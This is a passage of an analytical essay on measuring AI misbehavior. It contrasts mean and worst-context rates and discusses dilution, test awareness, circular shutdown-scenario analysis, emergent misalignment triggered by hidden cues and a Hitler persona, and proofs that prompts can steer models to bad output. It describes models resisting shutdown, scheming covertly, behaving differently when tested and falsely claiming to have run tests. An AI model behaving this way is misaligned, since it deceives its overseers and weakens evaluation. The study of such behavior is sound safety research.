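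Neither dataset can measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one incident in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of one million.

### Adding harmless prompts

Adding prompts on which a model never misbehaves lowers its mean rate, even though the model has not changed. If these prompts make up a share s of the new test set and the rest is the old set, the mean falls from M to (1 − s) · M. Adding 90,000 such contexts to the 10,000 in the earlier example cuts model B's mean rate from 0.00045 to 0.000045. It also cuts model C's 99.9th percentile from 0.05 to 0, but the worst-context values do not change.

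Dilution can happen without any intention to mislead. Suppose a service handles a million messages a month, 1,000 of them harmful requests, and the model helps with 5 percent of those. That is 50 incidents, or 5 per 100,000 messages. If ordinary use doubles the next month and harmful requests stay at 1,000, there are still 50 incidents, but the rate roughly halves. Retraining the model to help with only 2.5 percent of harmful requests would have produced about the same rate in the first month, with 25 incidents instead of 50.

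The expected number of incidents is a safer guide here than the rate, since N rises as M falls and their product stays the same. Evaluators can also split the mean by type of request:

M = Σ (share of type g in all use) · (mean rate within type g)

The share of requests that belong to a type describes the users, while the rate of misbehavior within that type mostly describes the model. In the example, the share of harmful requests fell from 0.1 to 0.05 percent while the model's rate on them stayed at 5 percent. Even with this split, someone can lower the rate on harmful requests by filling that category with mild ones that the model always refuses.

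### Prompts that models have already failed

Most safety tests contain far more risky prompts than ordinary use does. For example, on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7 percent of the relevant prompts. It did so in 0.039 percent of its replies in actual use, so the test rate was about 150 times the rate in use.

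The size of the exaggeration varies, which can distort comparisons between models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent on the Challenging Prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. On extremist content, all four models scored zero in the test, while their real rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. Of the 13 real-use rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the Challenging Prompts predicted the right direction for 7 and the replayed conversations for 12.

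Choosing prompts by an earlier model's failures also makes later models look safer than they are. A new model that fails just as often overall, but on different prompts, will fail less often on a collection of its predecessor's mistakes. OpenAI still uses such tests to stress-test models in rare, severe situations, where a sample of ordinary traffic would contain too few cases to learn from.

Models can also often tell test prompts from real ones. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of samples from each group of conventional tests, which included mathematics and coding problems. In a set of tests for scheming, where a model might covertly work against its instructions, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation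 in 26.8 percent of samples, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. If a model behaves better or worse when it recognizes a test, reweighting the test prompts won't recover its rate of misbehavior in ordinary use, because p(c) itself was measured in contexts the model can recognize as tests.

### Circular analysis

Selection is strongest when researchers write a scenario and keep changing it until the model misbehaves. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of their simulated workplaces, and they believe that misalignment researchers commonly have to alter environments until some appears. The same model would have a different rate in such an environment if the researchers had stopped changing it earlier or later.

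Järviniemi and colleagues warn against what they call circular analysis. In their example, researchers write a scenario in which a model faces being shut down, and see no misbehavior. They keep revising the scenario until the model misbehaves. Then they remove the threat of shutdown, the model misbehaves less often, and they conclude that it was trying to preserve itself. But the rate of misbehavior would probably have fallen after almost any change, because they had picked the scenario for its unusually high rate.

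For example, suppose the researchers try 50 versions of the scenario with 20 samples each, and the true probability of misbehavior is 2 percent in every version. There is a 95 percent chance that at least one version will produce two or more bad responses, an apparent rate of 10 percent or higher. If they keep that version, remove the threat and test again, the rate will probably drop toward 2 percent even though the threat has no effect.

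Drawing fresh samples from the unchanged version would expose this error, but it wouldn't help if the chosen version really has a high p(c) because of an accident of wording. Removing the threat might then lower the rate just by changing the wording, as many other edits would.

To limit the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on random combinations of their factors and on random models, so they kept a revision only if it raised misbehavior in general, with or without a threat. They think this protects their comparisons between factors but not the rates themselves, and they say it is unclear how well the results apply to more natural settings.

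A model that resists shutdown in a purpose-built scenario may have a general tendency toward self-preservation. Alternatively, the researchers may have found a context that exploits the model's weakness to unusual input, in which case they could have pushed it into almost any behavior. The same rate fits both explanations, which is one reason the researchers study changes in a rate and put little weight on its level. Adding and removing the threat of shutdown, while leaving the rest of the scenario alone, gives evidence about which explanation is right.

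### One mean over eight questions

Research on emergent misalignment uses a much smaller context distribution. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, for instance by promoting anti-human views.

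Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, measured this with eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. They sampled 100 answers to each question at temperature 1 and had a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They discarded answers with a coherence score below 30 and counted each remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 50. Each model's result is the mean probability of a misaligned answer across the eight questions. They repeated the fine-tuning three times in each setting to get error bars.

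The test's design gives each question a weight of one-eighth, regardless of how often people ask such questions. A score of 0.125 may come from a single question that always draws a misaligned answer, and adding eight questions about arithmetic would probably halve the score.

Discarding incoherent answers changes the denominator too. If 40 of the 100 answers to a question are incoherent and 12 of the other 60 are misaligned, the recorded rate is 12 out of 60, or 20 percent, although a user would get a coherent misaligned answer only 12 percent of the time. Fine-tuning can make a model less coherent, so the size of this adjustment may differ between the models being compared.

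Taking a hundred samples per question also makes the score look like a more precise estimate of the mean over all questions than it is. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 40 percent of the time on half of all possible questions and never on the other half, so its true mean is 0.2. For eight randomly chosen questions with 100 answers each, the variance formula in the previous section gives a standard error of about 0.07, nearly all of it from the choice of questions. Sampling noise alone would give about 0.01. Repeating the fine-tuning and testing on the same eight questions does not reduce the error from the choice of questions.

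The protocol works better for comparing models on the same questions, which is how Tan and colleagues used it. They added a sentence to the fine-tuning data telling the model that it was evil, then left the sentence out when testing. This "inoculation" greatly lowered the score after fine-tuning on three datasets, which is good evidence that the treatment had an effect.

It is weaker evidence that the treated models were aligned. Other system prompts still brought out broad misbehavior, including one that only told the model it writes insecure code. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a special marker and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. This model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and aligned answers otherwise. Its mean rate is close to zero if no test prompts contain the marker and rises as more of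 them do, so the result depends largely on which prompts the evaluator chooses.

### Dispositions and suitable proportions

Philosophers face the same difficulty with everyday dispositions such as fragility. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped.

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) argue that this account and its refinements fail, partly because of what they call Achilles' heels. One of their examples is a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. Nobody would call the block fragile, even though that drop would break it. Conversely, a crystal glass is still fragile even if one odd way of dropping it leaves it whole.

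They propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. The glass is fragile because it breaks in a large enough proportion of falls, and the block is not because it rarely breaks. The account also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another. On this account, model B is much like the block, since five bad contexts in 10,000 are a very small proportion.

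A proportion depends on what is counted. Suppose a glass breaks whenever it falls from more than one meter, and falls can be from any height up to two meters. If equal ranges of height count equally, the glass breaks in half the cases. If equal ranges of impact speed count equally, it breaks in about 29 percent of them, because speed grows with the square root of height. The glass's properties don't determine which weighting is right. Evaluators must likewise choose whether to count requests, wordings or strings of tokens.

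Vetter (2012), in *On linking dispositions and which conditionals?*, accepts the idea of a proportion but asks how specific the cases should be. Suppose an object has a 99 percent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. It is surely fragile, yet it would not definitely break in any kind of fall. Manley and Wasserman could count the kinds of fall in which it would probably break, but Vetter objects that this requires two thresholds, one for how probable breaking must be and one for how many kinds of fall must reach that probability. She prefers to make each case specific enough to include the outcome, and then to count once.

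Her version corresponds to the mean rate, the weighted proportion of all context-response pairs in which the response is bad. The version with two thresholds is closer to a tail quantile, which also combines a level of p(c) with a share of contexts. Manley and Wasserman themselves note that a case in which breaking is very probable should count more toward fragility than one in which it is moderately probable. The mean has this property, but a count of the contexts above a threshold does not.

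Vetter also asks what the proportion is supposed to be suitable for. A typical fragile glass might break in 70 percent of the cases in which someone drops it. If we count all situations, most of which the glass spends safely in a cupboard, it may break in fewer than 1 percent. The glass is equally fragile either way, so the suitable proportion can lie almost anywhere between never and always, and an account that allows this tells us very little. She suggests counting all situations and setting a uniformly low threshold.

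For a deployed model, production traffic supplies weights for averaging over prompts, whereas philosophers have no such weights for the ways a glass might fall. The traffic weights are the right ones for predicting incidents among the same users. They are less suited to describing the model's dispositions. A model can have a low mean rate simply because few of its current users send it the prompts on which it fails, just as a fragile glass can remain unbroken because it stays in a cupboard.

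## The worst context and how far it depends on the search

The worst-context value W is the largest p(c) in the allowed set S. Unlike the mean rate, it does not depend on how often each context occurs. An evaluator who tests only some of the contexts in S can't rule out a higher p(c) among the rest, so the highest p(c) found is only a lower bound on W. How close this bound is to W depends on the search.

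### What a low maximum would guarantee

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so M ≤ W for every context distribution on S. If an evaluator knew that W was at most 1 in 100,000, the mean rate would also be at most 1 in 100,000 for today's users, next year's users, or a single customer with unusual habits.

The same bound covers repeated use. However the contexts come about, even if somebody chooses each one after reading the earlier replies, the chance of at least one incident in N uses is at most

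1 − (1 − W)^N

With W = 0.00001 and 1,000 uses, that is about 1 percent. The corresponding formula for the mean rate holds only if every use has a fresh, independent context.

These guarantees need an upper bound on W, but testing supplies a lower one. One context with a confirmed p(c) above the threshold is enough to fail a model, but establishing a pass by testing requires good results in every context in S. That is possible when S is small, for instance if a company's software only sends the model one of 200 fixed messages. If S is everything a person could type, nobody can test it all, and some people argue that every language model would fail.

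### Misbehavior behind a cue

Much of the case for looking at the worst contexts comes from models that misbehave almost only when a prompt contains a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing the harmful training examples with harmless ones, training the model on harmless examples afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the harmful behavior seems acceptable. Inoculation is one version of the third.

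All three methods can nearly eliminate misbehavior on the eight standard questions. The team then changed the questions or the system prompt to resemble the harmful training data, and sampled 100 answers per question. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over the eight questions.

| Training | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Request to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
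| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Same | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Same | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Same | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Same | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Mention of preparing a class | Near 0 | 7.1% |

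The size of the effect varies a lot. Later training on ordinary chats removed nearly all of the misbehavior, with or without the cue. The classroom cue had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time.

The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7 percent of answers were misaligned, as were 4.3 percent of answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved on several questions unrelated to the sea.

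This misbehavior would barely affect a mean over ordinary traffic. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contains the Python cue, a rate of 22.3 percent in those conversations adds about 0.02 percentage points to the mean. But someone whose software puts every question into such a template would have the cue in every conversation.

The rates in the table are still averages, so they understate the worst context. After the 10,000 ordinary chats, GPT-4o's remaining misbehavior came mostly from two of the eight questions. If all of it came from those two, their average rate was about 1.6 percent, compared with 0.41 percent across all eight.

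### Inoculation and its triggers

Tan and colleagues had already found that some system prompts bring misbehavior back in inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with harmless prompts, such as one that describes the model as "maximally truth-seeking". The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not misbehave under these prompts. This reduces the worry about circular analysis, because the prompts are not simply strange inputs that make any model misbehave.

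In another experiment, the team inoculated GPT-4.1 against a Hitler persona, which the model learns from 90 training examples with a distinctive answer format. Given that format and no system prompt, models without inoculation named themselves Hitler in 31 percent of replies. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so in at most 1 percent. With the inoculation sentence as the system prompt, the inoculated models named themselves Hitler almost every time, excluding one model in which inoculation had failed.

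So inoculation lowered the rate under the default prompt and probably raised the maximum. The gap between the maximums is smaller than the gap between 31 percent and nearly 100 percent, though, because the models without inoculation reached 69 percent under a system prompt other than the default.

Two changes to the training data reduced the effect of the cue without removing it. Under its inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own outputs, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1 percent when the training data included written reasoning, compared with 18.4 percent in an earlier run without it.

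### How well the result holds up

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, reproduced the pattern with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on bad security, legal or medical advice and mixed in general safety examples. The rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions fell to between 1.9 and 5.6 percent. Adding one sentence about the user's situation in the same field, with no request in it, raised the rates to 18.9, 41.9 and 58.2 percent. Adding a sentence about an everyday matter had a much smaller effect.

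The remedy was to attach sentences from the training prompts to the safety examples, so that the model is also trained on good answers in those situations. This cut the rates with the cue present to 2.6, 6.1 and 12.8 percent.

How much the remedy improved the worst-context value W depends on S. Mai and Kaczér wanted to leave the narrow task alone, and the treated models still gave bad advice more than 90 percent of the time when users directly asked for advice in the field. W is therefore above 0.9 with or without the remedy if S includes those requests, but the remedy lowers W substantially if S contains only general questions with a cue. Mai and Kaczér also warn that other triggers may exist even if the rate is low under their cues.

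There are reasons to doubt the exact numbers. These studies count only coherent answers. About 40 percent of the answers Mai and Kaczér's untreated models gave to cued questions were incoherent, and excluding them inflated those models' cued rates. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is brittle and that an apparently quick recovery from it was largely an artifact of response lengths in the training data. Chance in training also affects the rates. Under one playful system prompt, some of Dubiński and colleagues' inoculated models never adopted the Hitler persona, while others adopted it in up to 90 percent of replies.

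The experiments also use small, artificial training sets. Dubiński and colleagues discuss the nearest evidence from a realistic setting, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In that study, safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on tests in which the model acted as an agent. Acting as an agent is a much broader "cue" than a mention of fish, and easier to test for.

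### Searching for an unknown cue

Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to look for because they had built the training data. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would guess the cues, or that anyone could search all possible triggers.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a rare cue. If 1 in 10,000 contexts contains the cue, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. An evaluator with access to the training data could write a prompt containing the cue on the first attempt. That evaluator and one who relied on random sampling would then report very different maxima for the same model because they knew different things about its training.

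Trying prompts similar to a known trigger only partly helps to find other triggers. Opposite instructions such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought back the Hitler persona, as did prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation sentence. With a different inoculation sentence, removing one descriptive word suppressed the persona, while some paraphrases with mostly different wording still produced it.

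Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested what the effective prompts have in common. Their inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models averaged 1.2 percent misaligned answers with no system prompt and 48.1 percent with the system prompt from training. They then measured how similar other system prompts were to the training context, both in their text and in the model's internal activity just before it answers. The rate of misbehavior had a rank correlation of 0.67 with text similarity and 0.89 with internal similarity. In a second experiment, on a habit of writing in capital letters, text similarity did not predict the behavior (−0.24), while internal similarity had a correlation of 0.90.

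This could make a search much more efficient, but it requires access to the model's internals and a known harmful context to compare against, and an outside evaluator usually has neither.

### The worst of eleven wordings

The number of contexts matters even when nobody has planted a cue. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured this for helpfulness rather than safety, on models that are now long out of date. They used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each of a set of ordinary requests, and people checked and corrected the paraphrases. A model's score is the estimated percentage chance that its reply beats one from GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. Low scores are bad here, so the worst case is the minimum score.

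For each request, they took the worst score among n wordings, and then averaged over requests and over every possible choice of n from the eleven. Llama-2-70B-chat's results were:

| Number of wordings | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 |
| 4 | 15.40 | 45.17 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 52.18 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 |

The model and its average score of 29.18 are the same in every row. Only the number of wordings changes, and the worst score falls by two-thirds.

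The worst score of 9.38 is probably not close to a floor. Each doubling of the number of wordings from one to eight lowers the worst score by 27 or 28 percent, and the rate of decline is slightly faster from eight to eleven. Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough because the scores level off, but the drop gets smaller only in points and hardly changes in proportion. Estimating the worst of a thousand wordings, however, would take assumptions about the ones nobody has tried.

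They also tried to identify the worst wording in advance, with little success. Across all seven models, the rankings of wordings agreed only weakly (0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1), and almost no wording was the worst for every model. Neither the predictability of a prompt's text to the model nor the model's internal activity was a useful guide. Kwon and colleagues had more success with internal activity, but they were looking for traces of one specific kind of training. When asked to choose between its best and worst wordings, Llama-2-70B-chat picked the better one 59 percent of the time. An evaluator therefore has to test the wordings on each model separately.

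Noise may account for part of the fall from 29.18 to 9.38. The study has no error bars, and the lowest of eleven noisy scores tends to be lower than the lowest of two even if all the wordings are equally good.

### Why the highest observed rate is too high

The same problem affects any search for the largest p(c). Suppose p(c) is exactly 0.01 in each of 1,000 contexts, so that W is also 0.01, and an evaluator samples 20 responses in each. A given context produces at least two bad responses with probability 0.0169, at least three with probability 0.0010 and at least four with probability 0.00004. Since there are 1,000 contexts, the chance that the highest count reaches k is

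1 − (1 − q)^1000

where q is the probability that one context reaches k. This is practically 1 for two bad responses, 63 percent for three and 4 percent for four. In about 96 percent of such tests, then, the highest observed rate will be 10 or 15 percent, although no context has a true rate above 1 percent.

The same 20,000 responses estimate the mean with a standard error of only 0.07 percentage points. Choosing the highest of 1,000 rough estimates favors contexts that happened to produce bad responses, so the highest observed rate isn't a valid lower bound on W, even though the true p(c) of any tested context is.

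Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it in rankings of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the top score among 173 models was 79.2 percent, which they estimate is 0.9 points too high. They also chose the top model using half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored it on the other half. The top score was off by 2.38 points on average. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes the same bias when a researcher tries several prompts and reports the best score on the data used to choose it.

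Xu and colleagues correct for the bias statistically because a benchmark has a fixed number of tasks. With a prompt, the evaluator can more simply sample the apparent worst context again and discard the first 20 responses when estimating its rate. If 500 fresh responses include about 5 bad ones, the original 15 percent was luck. If they include 75, the context's rate is near 15 percent, and the evaluator can be fairly confident that W is at least 12 percent.

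Sampling more heavily from the start is a solution that requires many more responses. At 500 per context, the evaluator would need 500,000 in total, and the highest observed rate would usually still be between 2 and 3 percent.

Retesting only the top context risks missing a worse one that happened to score better in the first round. In the example, the evaluator could draw 100 fresh responses in each of the about 17 contexts that would show two or more bad responses. The highest of those 17 new rates would again be too high, usually 3 or 4 percent, so the top context needs one more fresh sample. A fresh sample is also needed when each new prompt depends on how earlier ones scored. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) evaluates the results of such searches on held-out data.

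If a judge consistently mistakes a certain kind of harmless reply for misbehavior, a search for the highest rate will tend to find the contexts that produce such replies, and fresh samples from those contexts won't correct the error. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge that guides a search from the one that scores its results. Using a different judge for the final count, or having people read the responses, gives some protection.

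### What to report with a maximum

A maximum means little without three pieces of information:

- **The allowed set.** Readers need to know which contexts counted, including whether the evaluator could change the system prompt and whether prompts that openly ask for bad behavior were in the set. Some of the highest rates in the inoculation studies come from a system prompt that tells the model to be evil, and many people would leave it out.
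- **The search method, in general terms.** Random draws, paraphrases and repeated revision of the most promising prompts can give very different results. It also matters what the searcher knew about the training data, and whether they developed the prompts on the model under test or on another one. None of this requires publishing the prompts.
- **The budget.** This means the number of contexts, the number of responses in each, and the rounds of revision, including attempts that led nowhere. The fresh responses behind the final estimate should appear separately.

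The evaluator should also report a separate maximum for each kind of misbehavior, because a low overall rate can hide large shifts in individual behaviors, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out.

Comparing two models' worst scores without knowing the search budget behind each can rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose another model's worst score on Cao and colleagues' requests is 12 after four wordings. That looks better than Llama-2-70B-chat's 9.38, but 9.38 is Llama's worst score over eleven wordings. Its worst over four was 15.40, which is better than 12. The budget matters even more when the concern is an attacker, who may be able to try far more prompts than the evaluator did.

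## The objection that every language model fails a worst-context test

Suppose an evaluator calls a model misaligned if p(c) exceeds a threshold in any context in the allowed set S, and S contains every text a person could type. If all capable models exceed the threshold in at least one context, they are all misaligned by this definition. The word then no longer distinguishes a model that sabotages its users' work from one that repeats a rude sentence on request.

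*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) proposes research into finding the contexts in which a model would misbehave. A commenter on the post objects that people can apparently get any language model to output whatever they want if they optimize the input enough, and that a definition of alignment that does not permit "a single context" with bad behavior therefore seems meaningless.

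Under plain sampling, a language model gives every token, and therefore every finite text, a probability above zero. Every model therefore fails at a threshold of zero, however safe it is. At a higher threshold, models can still differ, as the three imaginary models in the first section do. For the objection to hold at every reasonable threshold, every capable model must have a context that brings p(c) close to 1, which is a strong premise.

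Even if every model fails the test, its warning can still be correct. If a skilled locksmith can open every lock on the market, that fact doesn't help anyone choose a lock, but a person with valuables should know it. The objection is a better argument against using the test to define "misaligned" than against using it to describe security.

### Copying text on request

The easiest way to get a language model to produce a particular sentence is to include it in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. A model that follows instructions well will repeat almost any text, and translators and proofreaders rely on this. If the judge looks only at the reply, a context that contains an insult and a request to repeat it has p(c) near 1. The worst-context value is then also near 1, whatever the model does in other contexts, while a model too weak to copy a sentence reliably would get a better (lower)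 value.

A judge who reads the context as well as the reply can assess what the reply adds. Repeating an insult that the user typed gives the user nothing new, and repeating a false claim on request does not mislead the user who asked for it. Suppose two models repeat whatever users paste, but only the second deceives them, by claiming to have run tests that it skipped. If the judge counts every false sentence as dishonest, both models have a worst-context value near 1. A judge who takes the context into account will fail only the second.

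Some copying still counts as misbehavior. An agent may delete somebody's files by running a command it copied from a web page. A model can also forward an insult to a third person. Other requests fall between copying and composing, such as when a user asks the model to finish a half-written threatening letter. Evaluators need a rule for how much a reply must add, or what it must cause, before it counts as misbehavior.

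Copying therefore gives little support to the objection. It shows a problem with judging replies out of context, which evaluators can fix while keeping the worst-context rule.

### A theorem about good and bad components

A more general argument comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one bad and one good:

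P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good components give to any sequence of sentences. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behavior, such as politeness. Three numbers describe the bad component:

- **Prior weight, α:** the share of the bad component in the mixture before the model receives a prompt. Training against bad behavior should make it small.
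- **Distinguishability, β:** a lower limit on how much evidence, on average, each further sentence from the bad component gives that it came from there and not from the good one. The evidence is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two components' probabilities for the sentence, and its unit is the nat.
- **Badness, γ:** an upper limit, below zero, on the bad component's average score. The component has to stay at or below this limit after every possible prompt.

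A prompt changes the weights of the two components by Bayes' rule. If the prompt s is more probable under the bad component than under the good one, the odds in favor of the bad component rise by the same ratio:

odds after s = α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If each sentence of the prompt gives β nats of evidence for the bad component, n sentences multiply that component's odds by e^(βn). The table shows the result for a prior weight of one in a million and β = 2, meaning each sentence is about 7.4 times as probable under the bad component.

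| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 7 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 8 | 8.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 485 | 99.8% |

The bad component's weight passes 50 percent at the seventh sentence and 99 percent at the tenth. Training that made the component's prior weight another million times smaller would delay both points by only seven sentences, because the prompt length needed grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

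Wolf and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, some prompt with a length of

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, for any positive ε. With the numbers above and ε = 0.01, that is 9.9 sentences. The formula is an upper bound, so a shorter prompt may also work.

This result can be stated in the terms used here by scoring a bad sentence −1 and any other sentence +1, which makes the average score in context c equal to 1 − 2p(c). If the bad component misbehaves at least 90 percent of the time after every prompt, γ is −0.8, and the theorem implies that the worst-context value is at least 0.9, provided S includes prompts of any length.

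Some common safeguards lengthen the prompt needed to cause misbehavior, but such a prompt still exists. Choosing the best of n sampled replies adds log(n)/β sentences, or about 3.5 for 1,000 replies when β is 2 nats per sentence. Under some further assumptions, a protective system prompt adds a number of sentences roughly proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's good replies are evidence for the good component, so a user has to supply enough text to outweigh them.

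Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama-2-13B-chat, using attitudes such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so they trained a copy of the model to express the bad side of each attitude, as a stand-in for P₋. For agreeableness, they estimated that log(1/α)/β was about 3, and the chat model did lose its good behavior after about three sentences from the stand-in. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

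Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the original model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. By the formula for the odds, a model with a prior weight of 1 in 10,000 and 2 nats per sentence reaches even odds after five sentences, while one with a prior weight of 1 in 100 million and 10 nats per sentence reaches them after two.

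The copying problem also arises here, because the scoring function ignores the prompt. A model that continues a page of disagreeable remarks with another disagreeable remark gets the same score as one that is rude to a polite user. Some people would call the first response a competent continuation.

### What the theorem assumes

An early critic of the theorem proposed a counterexample in which a model opens a text with sentence C 20 percent of the time and never produces C anywhere else. C is the model's only bad sentence. The model therefore misbehaves with probability 0.2 when it has no prompt and with probability 0 after any prompt, so no prompt can make misbehavior likely.

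Another reader noticed that the critic had mistakenly treated the part of the model that opens with C as the bad component, though this part stops being bad after one sentence. The theorem requires the bad component to stay bad after every prompt, but the critic thought it only had to be bad after one. The critic withdrew the counterexample but still found the theorem uninformative. If bad behavior is possible after every prompt, and a prompt can always supply more evidence for the bad component, then in the critic's view it is unsurprising that enough evidence makes bad behavior probable.

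A further criticism is that the objection depends mostly on the mixture assumption. A model could ignore its prompt and make each sentence bad with probability one in a million, independently of the others. Then p(c) would be one in a million in every context, and so would the mean rate and the worst-context value, however easy it was to tell bad sentences from good ones.

The theorem does not apply to this model because the mixture has to hold for whole texts, not just single sentences. The model produces two bad sentences in a row with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹². A component with a weight of one in a million that always produced bad sentences would make that probability at least 10⁻⁶. The mismatch grows with longer runs, so no component that is always bad can have a fixed positive weight in this model.

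Wolf and colleagues are right that any language model can be written as a mixture of two distributions, but they also make the more demanding assumption that one of the two stays bad through texts of any length. Under that assumption, the model behaves as if it had a hidden character, good or bad, that is fixed for the whole text, and each sentence of the prompt were evidence about which character it has. A model that can disregard part of its prompt, or change character partway through the text, need not behave like this.

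For example, suppose that before each sentence a model switches from its bad mode to its good mode with probability 0.9, and from good to bad with probability one in a million. The weight of the bad mode for the next sentence then cannot exceed 0.1, however much bad text the prompt contains. If the good mode never misbehaves, the worst-context value is also at most 0.1.

Real models respond to their prompts, so the model that ignores its prompt is only a logical test of the theorem. The model that recovers is more realistic, and developers could train for it. Whether a bad character persists after a prompt establishes it depends on the model. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that it did persist in one model from 2023, for fairly mild attitudes and over a few sentences. The objection holds only if the same is true of serious misbehavior in every capable model, which the theorem does not establish.

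### Steering a model to a chosen output

Also in 2023, two groups studied prompts using control theory, the branch of engineering for steering a system, such as an aircraft, into a chosen state. In this approach, an output is reachable from a starting text if adding some prompt makes the model produce it.

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argued mathematically that a well-trained chatbot can reach any meaning, though perhaps with only a small probability. They also gave conditions under which a user could steer it to any meaning almost surely. Their argument covers only meaningful sentences, which they describe as those a person could have spoken and would understand. They offer no experiments to support the argument, so whether it applies to real models depends on whether those models meet the conditions.

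They also point out that a designer can add safeguards that keep the model away from undesirable states, much as a robot's route planner avoids obstacles. The service may then pass in a context where the bare model fails, so an evaluator has to decide whether p(c) describes the bare model or the service with its safeguards.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested three early models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took passages from Wikipedia, picked a target token and looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, made the target the model's most probable next token. They found such a prompt at least 97 percent of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia, and at least 85 percent of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens that were most probable without the prompt. In some cases, a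 prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least probable tokens the most probable.

These results are good evidence that an output with a low probability in one context can have a high probability in another. But each target was a single token, which is far from a long, coherent harmful plan, and the passages had nothing to do with misbehavior. Bhargava and colleagues also proved that limited control of the input restricts what a self-attention head, one component of a language model, can output, so it is not true in general that a short prompt can produce any output.

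A language model represents each input token as a long list of numbers. The commenter who raised the triviality objection cites an estimate that someone who could freely set the numbers for one token could dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50 percent success rate. The commenter acknowledges that ordinary users have less control, because they can only choose among existing tokens.

If S contains every possible text, it is reasonable to guess that most current models have a worst-context value near 1, though nobody has proved this for all of them. An evaluator who accepts this guess can still try to keep the rule by restricting S, changing what counts as misbehavior or limiting the search.

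### Restricting the allowed contexts

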